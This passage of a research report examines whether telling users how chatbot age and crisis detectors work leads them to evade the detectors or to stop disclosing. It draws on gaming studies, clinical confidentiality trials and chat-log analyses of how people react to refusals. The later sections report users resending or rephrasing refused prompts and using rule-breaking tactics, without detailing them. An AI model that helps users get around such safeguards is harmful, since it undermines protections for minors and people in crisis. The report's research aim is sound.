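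The measure of error also doesn't show who benefited. A low earner who makes extra calls to look rich is evading, as this report uses the term, but a high earner who makes the same calls after the app wrongly scored them as poor is correcting an error. Root mean squared error combines the two, along with high earners who overshoot and get too much. It can't be converted into recall, so "23% worse" doesn't mean that 23% of people evaded successfully.

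In the fourth week of January 2020, one of the experiment's challenges rewarded participants if the app predicted that they were younger than the median age. The researchers had to discard the result because a change in how the survey stored birth years left about 90% of participants without one on record. The result would have covered only adults, but it would have been the only direct test of whether people who know an age formula can look younger than they are.

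### Colombia and Indonesia

Björkegren and colleagues also cite two studies about people gaming the rules of public programmes, but neither isolates the effect of disclosure. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility formula for a benefit programme. Camacho and Conover estimated in 2011 that the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the National Health and Social Security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and families borrowing and lending children.

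Disclosure clearly came first in Colombia, and the sums were large. But nobody chose at random which officials would learn the formula, so other changes at the time may have contributed. The formula also went to officials, who could help many families at once and so had more to gain from it than a single applicant would. That makes Colombia a poor guide to what one teenager would do with a notice about herself.

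The Indonesian study has the cleaner comparison, but it tested the effect of asking a question rather than explaining a rule. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) ran a nationwide experiment that added a question about flat-screen televisions to the census. The question caused people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem less wealthy. People had drawn their own conclusions about why the government wanted to know.

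In Indonesia, even a hint had an effect, perhaps because people only had to give a different answer, whereas in Kenya they had to change how they used their phones for a week. If the same holds for chatbots, a notice will change what users say about themselves, such as their age, sooner than it changes habits such as the times of day they chat. Crisis detection relies heavily on what people say, so the Indonesian result is more worrying for it than the Kenyan one. But people in crisis may have more reason to be truthful, because they may miss a useful reply if they play down their despair, while an Indonesian household lost nothing by leaving out its television.

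### Explaining a chatbot's refusal

Researchers have also tested whether people accept a chatbot's refusal more readily when it comes with a reason. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned 599 people to five groups and had each person evaluate 18 responses to general questions. All five groups saw correct answers and hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible). Four of the groups also saw refusals, either few or many, with or without an explanation. The refusals had nothing to do with safety. The explanations were that the chatbot had too little information or that its information conflicted.

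People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals. They preferred hallucinations to refusals even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers. Explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. Even with explanations, people who saw a few refusals were slightly less satisfied overall than people who saw none. Refusing some questions also didn't lead participants to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate.

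Earlier experiments, as Nahar and colleagues summarise them, had similar results. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief refusals without a reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people viewed refusals with explanations more favourably than blunt ones but still preferred the chatbot to comply. Pasch's work, which is more closely related to safety, showed that users rated a chatbot substantially lower for refusing on ethical grounds.

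These findings concern satisfaction and perception, not evasion. Nahar and colleagues prepared their responses in advance, so participants who disliked a refusal could not get around it. A dissatisfied user of a real chatbot might rephrase the request or give up, and a satisfaction score doesn't show which.

The refusal experiments raise a possibility that the Kenyan one didn't test, which is that an explanation may change how much people want the better decision. Björkegren and colleagues offered the same rewards whether or not people knew the formula, so they could only observe what happens when disclosure changes how people rate their chances. A teenager who finds the reason for a restriction sensible has less desire to escape it, and may not try even if she could. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the preference for hallucinations over refusals suggests that people want an answer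 badly enough to resist a good explanation. But a trial that gave people only a list of signals, with no reason for the detection, could overstate how much evasion a well-written notice would cause.

The frequency of switches could matter in the same way. OpenAI's safety router worked message by message, so a single emotional conversation might have triggered many switches. If users respond to explained switches as they do to explained refusals, a notice might help them accept an occasional switch but do little for someone who sees one every few minutes.

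### What carries over to teenagers and people in crisis

Most of the Kenyan design carries over to age prediction. Researchers can randomise what people know while keeping the detector and its consequences the same, then compare the detector's predictions with separately confirmed birth dates. They can also use the robust formula, which gives less weight to signals that people can easily change. In Kenya, it reduced the accuracy lost to disclosure by 59%, and it was no less accurate than the standard formula when both were secret. A company worried about a notice that lists its signals could therefore change the detector instead of withholding the notice. However, the Kenyan estimates of how hard it is to change texting and calling habits don't show which chat signals are easy to change.

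The size of the effect can't be applied directly to teen and crisis detection, and it isn't clear whether it would be too high or too low. Kenyan participants were openly invited to game the app, earned cash if they succeeded and faced no penalty for trying, which probably encouraged more gaming than an ordinary notice would. But each challenge lasted only a week, while a teenager may want the adult version for months and can share tips with friends. Losing features is also different from missing a bonus. When the researchers deducted money for a behaviour instead of paying for it, people seemed to respond less, although they tested few deductions.

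The participants were all adults, and none were recruited for being in distress. The researchers considered having the app guess people's scores on a depression questionnaire but never used this as a challenge. Everyone in the experiment also had the same simple aim, a larger payment, whereas people in crisis don't share such an aim.

Distress is also harder to study than income because it can change within a conversation, partly in response to the notice itself. A participant's income stayed the same whatever she read about the formula, so the researchers had a fixed value to check against. Researchers studying distress would need an independent measure of it.

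Finally, the Kenyan formulas used numbers such as calls per week. A participant could text less for a few days and still tell her friends whatever mattered. A chatbot's crisis detector analyzes the same words a person uses to ask for help, so changing those words can change the help they get. The experiment also couldn't measure withdrawal, because the analysis left out every week in which someone declined the challenge or failed to upload their data. Deciding how many calls to make for ten dollars is different from deciding whether to tell a listener something painful, knowing the listener may act on it. Trials of confidentiality assurances come much closer to the decision to disclose.

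## What confidentiality warnings do to what teenagers and patients disclose

Doctors and therapists normally keep what patients tell them private, but they may have to act if someone is in serious danger, for instance by telling a teenager's parents or arranging a hospital stay. Clinicians who explain this in advance are giving something like a signal notice for crisis detection, because the patient learns what kind of statement leads to action. A good explanation also covers what the clinician would do, which none of the three kinds of chatbot notice has to include.

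Most studies rely on what people say they would tell a clinician, or what they remember telling one. A few compare what people actually disclosed under different conditions. Those comparisons deserve more weight, because someone who expects to be candid may change their mind when a parent or a hospital is involved.

### A doctor's promise, with and without exceptions

Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, ran a randomised trial with 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California. The students came from mandatory classes, where 92% took part, so the sample wasn't limited to teenagers particularly interested in the subject. Each student listened to one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, who promised unconditional confidentiality, promised conditional confidentiality,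 or didn't mention confidentiality. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. The promises had a larger effect on the share willing to seek future care from the doctor, raising it from 53% to 67%.

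The conditional promise is the relevant one for chatbots, because a company that acts on signs of crisis can't honestly promise unconditional confidentiality. Attaching conditions lowered the share of students who would return from 72% to 62%, but that is still nine points higher than the 53% among students who heard nothing about confidentiality. The abstract doesn't include a test of that nine-point difference, and a simple calculation from the group sizes puts it anywhere between about −1 and 19 points. There is no sign in the trial that a conditional promise is worse than saying nothing about confidentiality, but the trial is not enough to establish that it's better.

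All of these results measure what students said they would do in an imaginary visit, not what they told a real doctor. The conditional recording also combined a warning with a promise of privacy. A chatbot notice that reads only "we look for signs of distress" gives the warning without the promise, so it could easily leave people less willing to disclose than the recording did.

Students who heard nothing about confidentiality presumably relied on their own assumptions, which may have been pessimistic. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), an earlier survey of high school students, found that only about a third knew they had a right to confidentiality for specific health issues. Among those with a regular source of care, 86% would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would see that doctor with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted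 to keep private.

### What people reported when someone might act on it

*Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) comes closer to testing a notice, because it studied what adolescents actually reported. Some of the adolescents in the research study got a consent form warning that providers might have to tell parents or other professionals if they reported being suicidal. Those who got the warning were 7% less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts, according to *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021).

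The phrase "7% less likely" leaves the size of the effect unclear. If 12% of adolescents would report suicidal thoughts without a warning, a relative reduction of 7% would lower that figure to about 11%, so the warning would deter few people. A reduction of seven percentage points would lower it to 5%, so the warning would deter more than half of those who would have spoken. Either way, the warning reduces disclosure, which is what companies worry about.

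In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), Anestis and Green found a similar pattern among soldiers. They gave 789 members of the US National Guard two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site mental health professionals, and that nobody would report their answers to the other. On the private measure, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% on the other.

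The answers behind these totals differed in both directions. The published percentages imply that about 45 soldiers reported suicidal thoughts only on the private measure, while about 18 reported them only on the measure that could get them referred. Some of the 18 may have wanted the referral, as the theory predicts for people who want help. But any two measures will also disagree by chance. If chance explains all 18, it probably explains a similar number of the 45, leaving about 27 who held back because of the possible referral. The researchers also didn't vary the order of the two measures, and that order may have influenced the answers.

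The National Guard study compares answers that soldiers knew had consequences with answers they knew did not. A chatbot company faces a different choice if it will alert a parent or change the model either way, because it is only deciding whether to tell users. The soldiers' answers show how strongly people avoid a consequence they know about, and the soldiers may also have feared for their careers.

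Disclosure also depends on who is listening. *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?* (Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, 2023) studied 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York, of whom 10.4% disclosed suicidal intent to a research assistant but only 5.6% to their clinician. The research assistants were typically psychology students in their early twenties. They met the patients up to two weeks after the clinicians did and used a different question to record intent, so the delay or the wording could account for part of the gap. The study didn't vary what clinicians or assistants said about confidentiality.

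### How many people hide suicidal thoughts, and why

Surveys find that roughly a third of people with suicidal thoughts have hidden them from a clinician. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 4,510 US adults from two online panels, one restricted to people aged 50 or over. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25, recruited through Facebook advertisements, who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Fox and colleagues advertised on Instagram for Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in mental health treatment and had a history of self-injury, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts.

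| Survey | What people remembered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Having at some point avoided telling a clinician about suicidal thoughts | 38% in the general sample, 37% among those aged 50 or over |
| McGillivray and colleagues | Not having told their mental health professional about suicidal thoughts | 39% |
| Fox and colleagues | Not having told a mental health provider who asked directly | 17% to 36%, depending on whether the question was about self-injury, suicidal thoughts or attempts |

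These figures rely on respondents' memories, and none of the samples is random. People who answer an advertisement for a study about suicidal thoughts may be more willing than most to discuss them, which would make the true rates higher than those reported. People with a bad experience of disclosure may also be especially keen to take part, which would have the opposite effect. The surveys also can't measure the effect of a warning, because respondents were acting on what they already believed would happen if they disclosed.

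Those beliefs were often about privacy. In the Australian survey, 133 of the 191 young people who hadn't told their clinician (about 70%) said they were concerned that it wouldn't stay confidential. Among the American teenagers, the most common reason for not being honest with a therapist was fear that the therapist would tell their parents, followed by fear of hospitalisation. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts. Seventy percent cited unwanted practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which clients thought could follow from disclosing even mild suicidal thoughts.

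People also withhold information out of embarrassment, so even complete privacy would not lead them to disclose everything. Levy and colleagues asked two samples of adults why they had concealed depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Embarrassment was the most common reason in both, given by 73% and 71%, while 57% and 53% said they did not want the information in their medical record.

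People deterred from seeking care by privacy concerns may also be at higher risk. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes an analysis of interviews with 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls in a national US study. Boys who gave confidentiality as a reason for not seeking care were more likely to have severe depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and past suicide attempts than boys who didn't. If chatbot users are similar, a warning that stops only a few of them from disclosing could still affect those it is most important to detect.

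### Students on monitored school devices

Many US schools use software to monitor what students do online, so their students resemble chatbot users more closely than patients do. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, surveyed high school students about this monitoring. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 48% of 348 students who said their school monitored them agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because of the monitoring, and 78% said it made them more careful about what they searched for. In a 2021 survey of 420 students, whose sample is described in CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides* (2021), the figures were 58% and 80%.

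Students reported how monitoring affects them, in answer to questions that named monitoring as the cause. CDT didn't measure what the students wrote or searched for, or what they would have done without monitoring. A student who said she was "more careful" could have chosen different words or not searched at all, so the answers don't distinguish evasion from withdrawal.

In the same survey, two thirds of students were comfortable with their school using monitoring to identify someone in a possible mental health crisis. But 78% of teachers at monitored schools reported that the software had flagged students for breaking disciplinary rules, and 54% reported that it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. Some students may therefore have been hiding things that could get them into trouble rather than signs of distress. A chatbot company that uses one monitoring system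 both to enforce rules and to detect crises could face the same problem, even if its notice about crises is kindly worded.

Most students who had used a school device remembered signing a form about it, but fewer than half of those who signed remembered any details about how the school would track them online. If a chatbot notice is as forgettable as that form, it will have little effect either way. Students may learn more from what happens to people they know. A third of monitored students said an adult had contacted them or another student about mental health because of something the monitoring picked up.

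### Silence, understatement and trust

People who fear the consequences of disclosure can also tell only part of the truth. *I just held it to myself* reports interviews with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth. One had told her therapist about the thoughts but not how serious they were. Another had downplayed thoughts of harming herself because she feared involuntary commitment. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes the same kind of partial disclosure among therapy patients. It also cites research by Blanchard and Farber in which 31% of patients had misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once and 21% had consistently lied about or withheld them.

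Understatement fits the definition of evasion, and it can be more dangerous than silence if the listener responds to a milder problem than the real one. But interviews can't establish how common it is, and surveys that only record whether someone disclosed suicidal thoughts may count partial disclosure as honesty. To compare evasion with withdrawal after a notice, researchers would need to measure how severe a problem people describe, as well as whether they mention suicide.

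There is also evidence that explaining the rules of confidentiality encourages disclosure. Young adults interviewed for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* feared that a professional might report them to the authorities or have them hospitalised, and some kept quiet because they didn't know the rules. One student held back from her university counsellor, saying "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of young patients, concludes that teaching them about confidentiality increases trust and acceptance of treatment, and that even brief conversations about it appear to make them more willing to disclose sensitive information.

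Blanchard and Farber likewise recommend that therapists explain clearly what leads to hospitalisation, since clients may have exaggerated ideas about it. But nearly half of their participants said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. An explanation can reduce the perceived threat only for clients who overestimate the risk.

Whether an honest notice encourages disclosure therefore depends on what people believed before they read it. Suppose talking about her suicidal thoughts is worth 2 units to a teenager, and her parents finding out would be a loss of 10 units. She talks if she thinks there is less than a 20% chance that they will find out. If she assumed the chance was 50% and a truthful notice convinces her that it's 5%, she starts talking. Another teenager with the same preferences, who assumed the conversation was private, stops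 talking if he learns that the chance is 30%. The same policy of openness can therefore increase disclosure on one service and reduce it on another, depending on how often each contacts parents and what its users expect.

Some of those expectations come from other users. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analysed 90 TikTok videos about hiding mental health problems, and 31 of them presented disclosure as leading to punishment, often hospitalisation. The people who post such videos aren't typical patients, but a teenager who has watched several may well expect a chatbot company to respond more harshly than it would. A vague, general notice wouldn't correct that expectation.

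Fox and colleagues compared teenagers by how their therapists had involved parents. Those whose therapists had only ever told parents without permission, or forced the teenager to tell them, reported the most hiding and lying afterwards and the lowest likelihood of disclosing again. Many of those whose therapists had only told parents with permission, or helped the teenager tell them, said the experience had made them more open in therapy. The first group had only 64 teenagers and the second 155, and therapists may have acted without permission in the more serious or hostile cases, so the method may not have caused the difference. Still, the finding suggests a possible advantage for OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, where users choose the adult, over a parental alert that a teenager had no say in.

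### What changes when the listener is a chatbot

A chatbot user has no relationship with a clinician, which could make disclosure more or less likely. McGillivray and colleagues found that young people who had a better working relationship with their therapist were more likely to have told them about suicidal thoughts. Each extra point on a scale from 19 to 114 was associated with 4% higher odds of disclosure, so ten extra points correspond to about 50% higher odds. Trust may have led to disclosure, or a good response to disclosure may have built trust. If trust led to disclosure, a warning from a company that the user has no reason to trust could discourage disclosure more than the same warning from a therapist.

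But people may also find it easier to tell a stranger or a machine. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can pass within a day, so some of those denials may have been true. Embarrassment was the main reason for silence among the adults in Levy and colleagues' study, and it probably matters less when nobody is there to judge. A notice that people may read the conversation would remove part of that advantage, while a notice that software looks for distress and then displays a helpline number would leave most of it intact.

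Leaving is also much easier with a chatbot. A teenager whose parents drive her to therapy may have to sit through the hour and hide what she feels, while a chatbot user can switch to a competitor's app. In Ford and colleagues' study, promises of confidentiality affected students' willingness to return more than their willingness to disclose, even though finding another doctor takes some effort. Chatbot users should therefore respond to a warning more by leaving and less by evading than patients do. Being able to leave at any moment may also make people more willing to open up, because it lowers the risk of starting.

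Clinicians also ask questions, whereas a crisis detector scans what users choose to write. If a doctor asks about suicidal thoughts, a patient who wants to hide them has to give a false answer, but a chatbot user can hide them by never raising the subject. Fox and colleagues found that teenagers were more likely to have disclosed when a provider had asked them directly, and 54% of the young Australians said that being asked would make them more likely to tell. If a chatbot asked gently and explained what would happen next, some users might disclose what a warning would otherwise lead them to withhold, although these surveys can't establish that they would.

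Anonymity could make a warning less frightening. If a company doesn't know who a user is, it can't easily call her parents or send the police, and a notice that says so may reassure her. But a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's isn't anonymous, and a user who thought she was anonymous may learn from the notice that she isn't. If she then stops mentioning how she feels, the company sees fewer messages about suicide, just as it would if fewer of its users were in crisis.

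## Observing users after a refusal, a mode switch or an age check

Chat logs record what people did, which most studies of confidentiality do not. They can show whether a user left after a particular event, sent the same message again or came back an hour later with a new version of it, but not why someone went silent.

A mode switch, with or without a notice, is the most important event for studying disclosure, but outsiders can't yet study it by observing what users do next. Their evidence from the 2025 routing episode consists of complaints and amateur tests. Two public collections that researchers often use, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain conversations from free chatbot websites but don't record mode switches or users' ages. Both do contain thousands of refusals, which resemble mode switches in that the user wanted one response and got a more cautious one.

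### How to track rephrasing

Researchers first have to choose a triggering event. A company can look up when its own system switched a user's mode, but outsiders have to recognise a refusal from its wording, and partial refusals are easy to misjudge. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, had two language models label the same responses as refusals or not, and the models agreed on 89% of the responses.

Rewording after a trigger also needs to be compared with a baseline, because people often reword requests anyway. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of sampled responses and were about as common before a complaint as before any other message. Most rewording is therefore a reaction to an ordinary bad answer, and only an increase over the baseline is evidence of the trigger's effect.

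The next choice is how long to observe users afterward. A window that's too short misses the teenager who tries again after school, and one that's too long picks up unrelated messages on the same subject. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) used a 120-minute window to count repeated prompts. That would suit a crisis banner, which appears at once. Age prediction draws on patterns over time, so a study of it would need to follow users for weeks.

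Researchers then need a measure of how similar two messages are. Deshmukh and colleagues split the beginning of each prompt into overlapping runs of three tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs two prompts share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two prompts have 20 runs each and share 14. Together they have 26 different runs, so the similarity is 14/26, or 0.54. Deshmukh and colleagues linked prompts that scored at least 0.5. Two annotators checked 100 pairs and agreed with the method every time, but the check was easy because the unrelated pairs were random prompts from different clusters. It couldn't measure how often the method misses a completely rewritten request. Comparing meaning instead of wording would catch more of those requests, but it would also link more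 messages that only share a subject.

Researchers need to link a user's separate conversations, because otherwise they could mistake someone who starts again in a new conversation for someone who gave up. Among the WildChat story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues could trace to an earlier version, 94.2% had the earlier version in a different conversation. The figure is probably lower for other kinds of revision, because they left out short requests to change a story within the same chat.

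WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, and one person can have several addresses. Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses that had sent nearly identical prompts, which risks treating strangers who copied the same prompt from a forum as one person. A company can more easily link conversations by account, but it loses track of anyone who logs out or opens a second account.

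### Labelling each retry

Finally, someone has to decide what each retry was for. A user who adds or explains details without trying to undo a classification is clarifying, as when a teenager in teen mode adds the missing second half of her algebra problem. If a user tries to undo the classification, the message alone can't show whether the retry is error correction or evasion, so the label depends on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a confirmed birth date.

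Where that evidence is missing, researchers can report a range. Suppose 100 users try to leave teen mode, and the company can confirm that 30 are minors and 50 are adults. Between 30 and 50 of the attempts are then evasion, because anywhere from none to all of the remaining 20 users could be minors. For crisis detection, the range will often be too wide to be useful, because nobody has a confirmed record of how a user felt at the time.

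Even labels that don't depend on such evidence are unreliable. Liu and colleagues sorted users' follow-up messages into six categories, including rephrasing, asking for clarification and correcting the model. Their two annotators agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the right category only 49% of the time and found 36% of the messages that contained any feedback. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check, because a poor labeller can hide a real effect. If one group retries 10 percentage points more often than another and the labeller finds 36% of retries in both, the measured difference shrinks to 3.6 points.

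Some users don't retry after a refusal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes how undergraduates responded when ChatGPT said it couldn't do something. One student, who had asked for an interview answer in ChatGPT's own voice, rewrote the request. Another replied with a one-word insult and left. These refusals were about the model's abilities rather than its rules, but they show why a study needs to count departures as well as retries.

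### Resent story prompts

Deshmukh and colleagues used these methods on 275,635 story prompts from WildChat, 43.5% of which contained sexual, fetish or body-humour content. The models refused about 23% of these explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others.

After a refusal, 17% of sensitive prompts were resends of the same text within 120 minutes, compared with 8% after other responses. The researchers made this comparison within each user, so the gap doesn't arise merely because persistent people get more refusals. If the 8% is a fair baseline, nearly half of the resends after a refusal would have happened anyway, perhaps because people wanted another version of a story.

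The nine-point excess is the best available figure for how often people respond to a refusal by repeating their prompt, but it isn't an evasion rate. It leaves out people who changed their prompt and includes people whose harmless story the model refused by mistake. It also comes from users who chose a free research site, many of whom wanted erotic fiction, so it can't be applied to teenagers or people in crisis.

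A study that starts from a refusal will also miss attempts to avoid being refused. Deshmukh and colleagues examined chains of revised prompts and found that, of the chains containing a prompt designed to get around a model's rules, 83.1% opened with one. They conclude that people who use this strategy usually begin with it. Some of those users may have learned it from refusals of earlier, unrelated requests, which the measure wouldn't show. After a signal notice, minors could likewise change their behaviour before the detector classifies them, so a study limited to users who had experienced a mode switch would underestimate evasion.

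Long chains of revisions aren't good evidence of evasion either. Explicit stories had chains 1.78 times as large as other stories by the same users. When the researchers kept only chains without a refusal, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large, so people mostly seem to have kept going because they were interested rather than to get around refusals.

### RAW

Kireyev studied the simpler question of whether a refusal makes people stop. Directly comparing refused requests with answered ones overstates the effect, because models refuse risky requests most often and the people who send those are less likely to continue whatever response they get. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Kireyev's adjusted estimate was 3 points.

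The adjustment relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. Chance largely determined which users got an answer, as it would in a randomized experiment.

For each conversation, T is 1 if the model refused the first message and 0 if it didn't. Y is 1 if the user sent another message in that conversation. X describes the first message, using a numerical summary of its meaning and a score for how risky an automatic moderation tool considered it. Kireyev analysed only messages with a score above 0.01, since models rarely refuse anything else, and estimated

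τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Y(1) is whether the user would continue after a refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would continue after an answer. The formula averages Y(1) − Y(0) over the conversations in which the model refused. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one conversation, so Kireyev trained models to predict the missing one. In one case, a user left after a refusal, and the predicted chance that she would have continued after an answer was 29%, so her conversation counts as 0 − 0.29 = −0.29. The method averages these differences, then corrects the average by checking the predictions against conversations in which the model answered similar prompts.

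The estimate is valid only under four assumptions:

1. Once content and risk score are taken into account, nothing else influences both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues.
2. Every kind of prompt in the analysis has some chance of a refusal and some chance of an answer.
3. What happens in one conversation doesn't affect what the user does in another.
4. Refusals can be treated as one kind of event, even though they vary in wording and length.

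Randomness makes the first assumption quite credible for identical prompts, but the estimate also relies on prompts that are only similar. Kireyev therefore calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 precisely measured cases, that influence would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. The third assumption is less credible, because many users sent the same request repeatedly. Kireyev widened the margins of error to allow for repeat users, but that doesn't remove any effect one conversation had on the next.

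The data covered 15 models and 354,127 conversations. Some models appear in more than one sample, so there are 19 cases, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table, "risky" means a WildChat sample that Kireyev drew entirely from messages above the risk cut-off.

| Model and sample | Effect of a refusal on continuing (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
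| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
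| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six results are compatible with no effect. When Kireyev used a different model to label the refusals, most of the larger drops remained, but the one for Vicuna-13b was no longer statistically significant.

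The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample, so the effect of a refusal depends on who is using the model. Kireyev warns against applying these figures to consumer products because both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers.

### What people did when they stayed

The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo came mostly from the same people submitting the same thing over and over, so it isn't strong evidence that refusals kept people interested. The estimate fell to +1.9 points when Kireyev compared refused prompts only with prompts from other users. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to users who kept trying to get the refused content. Of their follow-up messages with any text, 78% retried or escalated the request, but that share is no higher than in the 13 cases as a whole, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

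Across all 13 cases, 58% of the follow-up messages with text retried or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% used tactics meant to break the model's rules, compared with 6.5% after the model complied. A company that measured only whether users stayed could therefore mistake resistance for acceptance. If a switch notice increased the number of messages after a mode switch, users might have understood the switch and carried on, or more of them might have been trying to undo it.

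Leaving a conversation can also mean either withdrawal or evasion. Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation, but Deshmukh and colleagues found that people often take a request to a new conversation, so some of the users who seemed to withdraw may have returned within minutes. To distinguish the two, a study would have to make Kireyev's comparison and also link each user's conversations.

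Kireyev's method also doesn't transfer directly to mode switches, because it needs the outcome to vary for the same prompt. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that its estimate was too imprecise to include with the other 13. With a detector that always gives the same message the same score, the outcome would vary even less. Researchers would need another source of nearly random variation, which a detector's threshold can provide.

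### Comparing users near a threshold

Suppose a company puts accounts in teen mode when their score is 0.70 or higher. A user at 0.71 and one at 0.69 probably behave almost identically, but only the first is switched to teen mode. If users just above the threshold later behave differently from those just below it, the switch is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

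On its own, the gap at the threshold measures the combined effect of the mode switch and any notice. To isolate the effect of the notice, the company can compare the gap before and after it starts sending one. In an invented example, all the users are confirmed minors, and the outcome is the share whose score falls by at least 0.1 within a month.

| | Just below the threshold | Just above it | Gap |
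|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switch without a notice | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Mode switch with an email | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

The switch alone adds two points and the email adds another four. Some of those four points could still come from withdrawal, since the detector has less text to assess when a teenager says less. The researchers would have to check whether these users discussed different things or just used the chatbot less.

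This comparison works only if nothing else changes at 0.70 and users can't place themselves precisely on one side of it. Someone who doesn't know her score can hardly aim for 0.69. If unusually many accounts clustered just below the threshold, that would suggest evasion, but it would also ruin the comparison, because the accounts on either side would no longer be alike.

The result applies only near the threshold. Minors who are easy to detect may react differently from those the detector nearly missed. Because OpenAI defaults to teen mode when it's unsure, the borderline group on ChatGPT probably includes many adults, so the company would need to confirm ages before calling anything evasion. With crisis detection, the people near the threshold have written something ambiguous. Their reaction to a helpline banner is weak evidence of how someone who has just described a suicide plan would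 react.

### Comparing regions with different dates

A company can also publish a notice in one region before another. The natural analysis is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the region without the notice from the change in the region with it. Say a company already runs the same age detector in regions A and B, and publishes a signal notice in A on 1 March and in B three months later. The invented figures below give recall among confirmed minors.

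| Region | December to February | March to May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (notice on 1 March) | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
| B (no notice until June) | 78% | 76% | −2 points |

The estimated effect of the notice is

(74 − 80) − (76 − 78) = −4 points

Recall fell by two points in B without any notice, perhaps because habits changed, so the researchers assume that it would also have fallen by two points in A. On that assumption, the notice caused the other four points of A's drop, or 400 more missed minors for every 10,000. If each of the four percentages came from a separate random sample of 2,000 minors, sampling error alone would give this effect a 95% interval from about −7.7 to −0.3 points. Even with 8,000 confirmed minors in total, the researchers could barely distinguish the effect from zero.

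The crucial assumption is that recall would have followed the same trend in both regions without the notice. A school holiday in A but not in B could violate this assumption, because one of the signals is the time of day people are active. Researchers can partly test the assumption by running the same calculation on two periods before the notice, when the result should be close to zero. Using more regions and dates also reduces the effect of any single local event.

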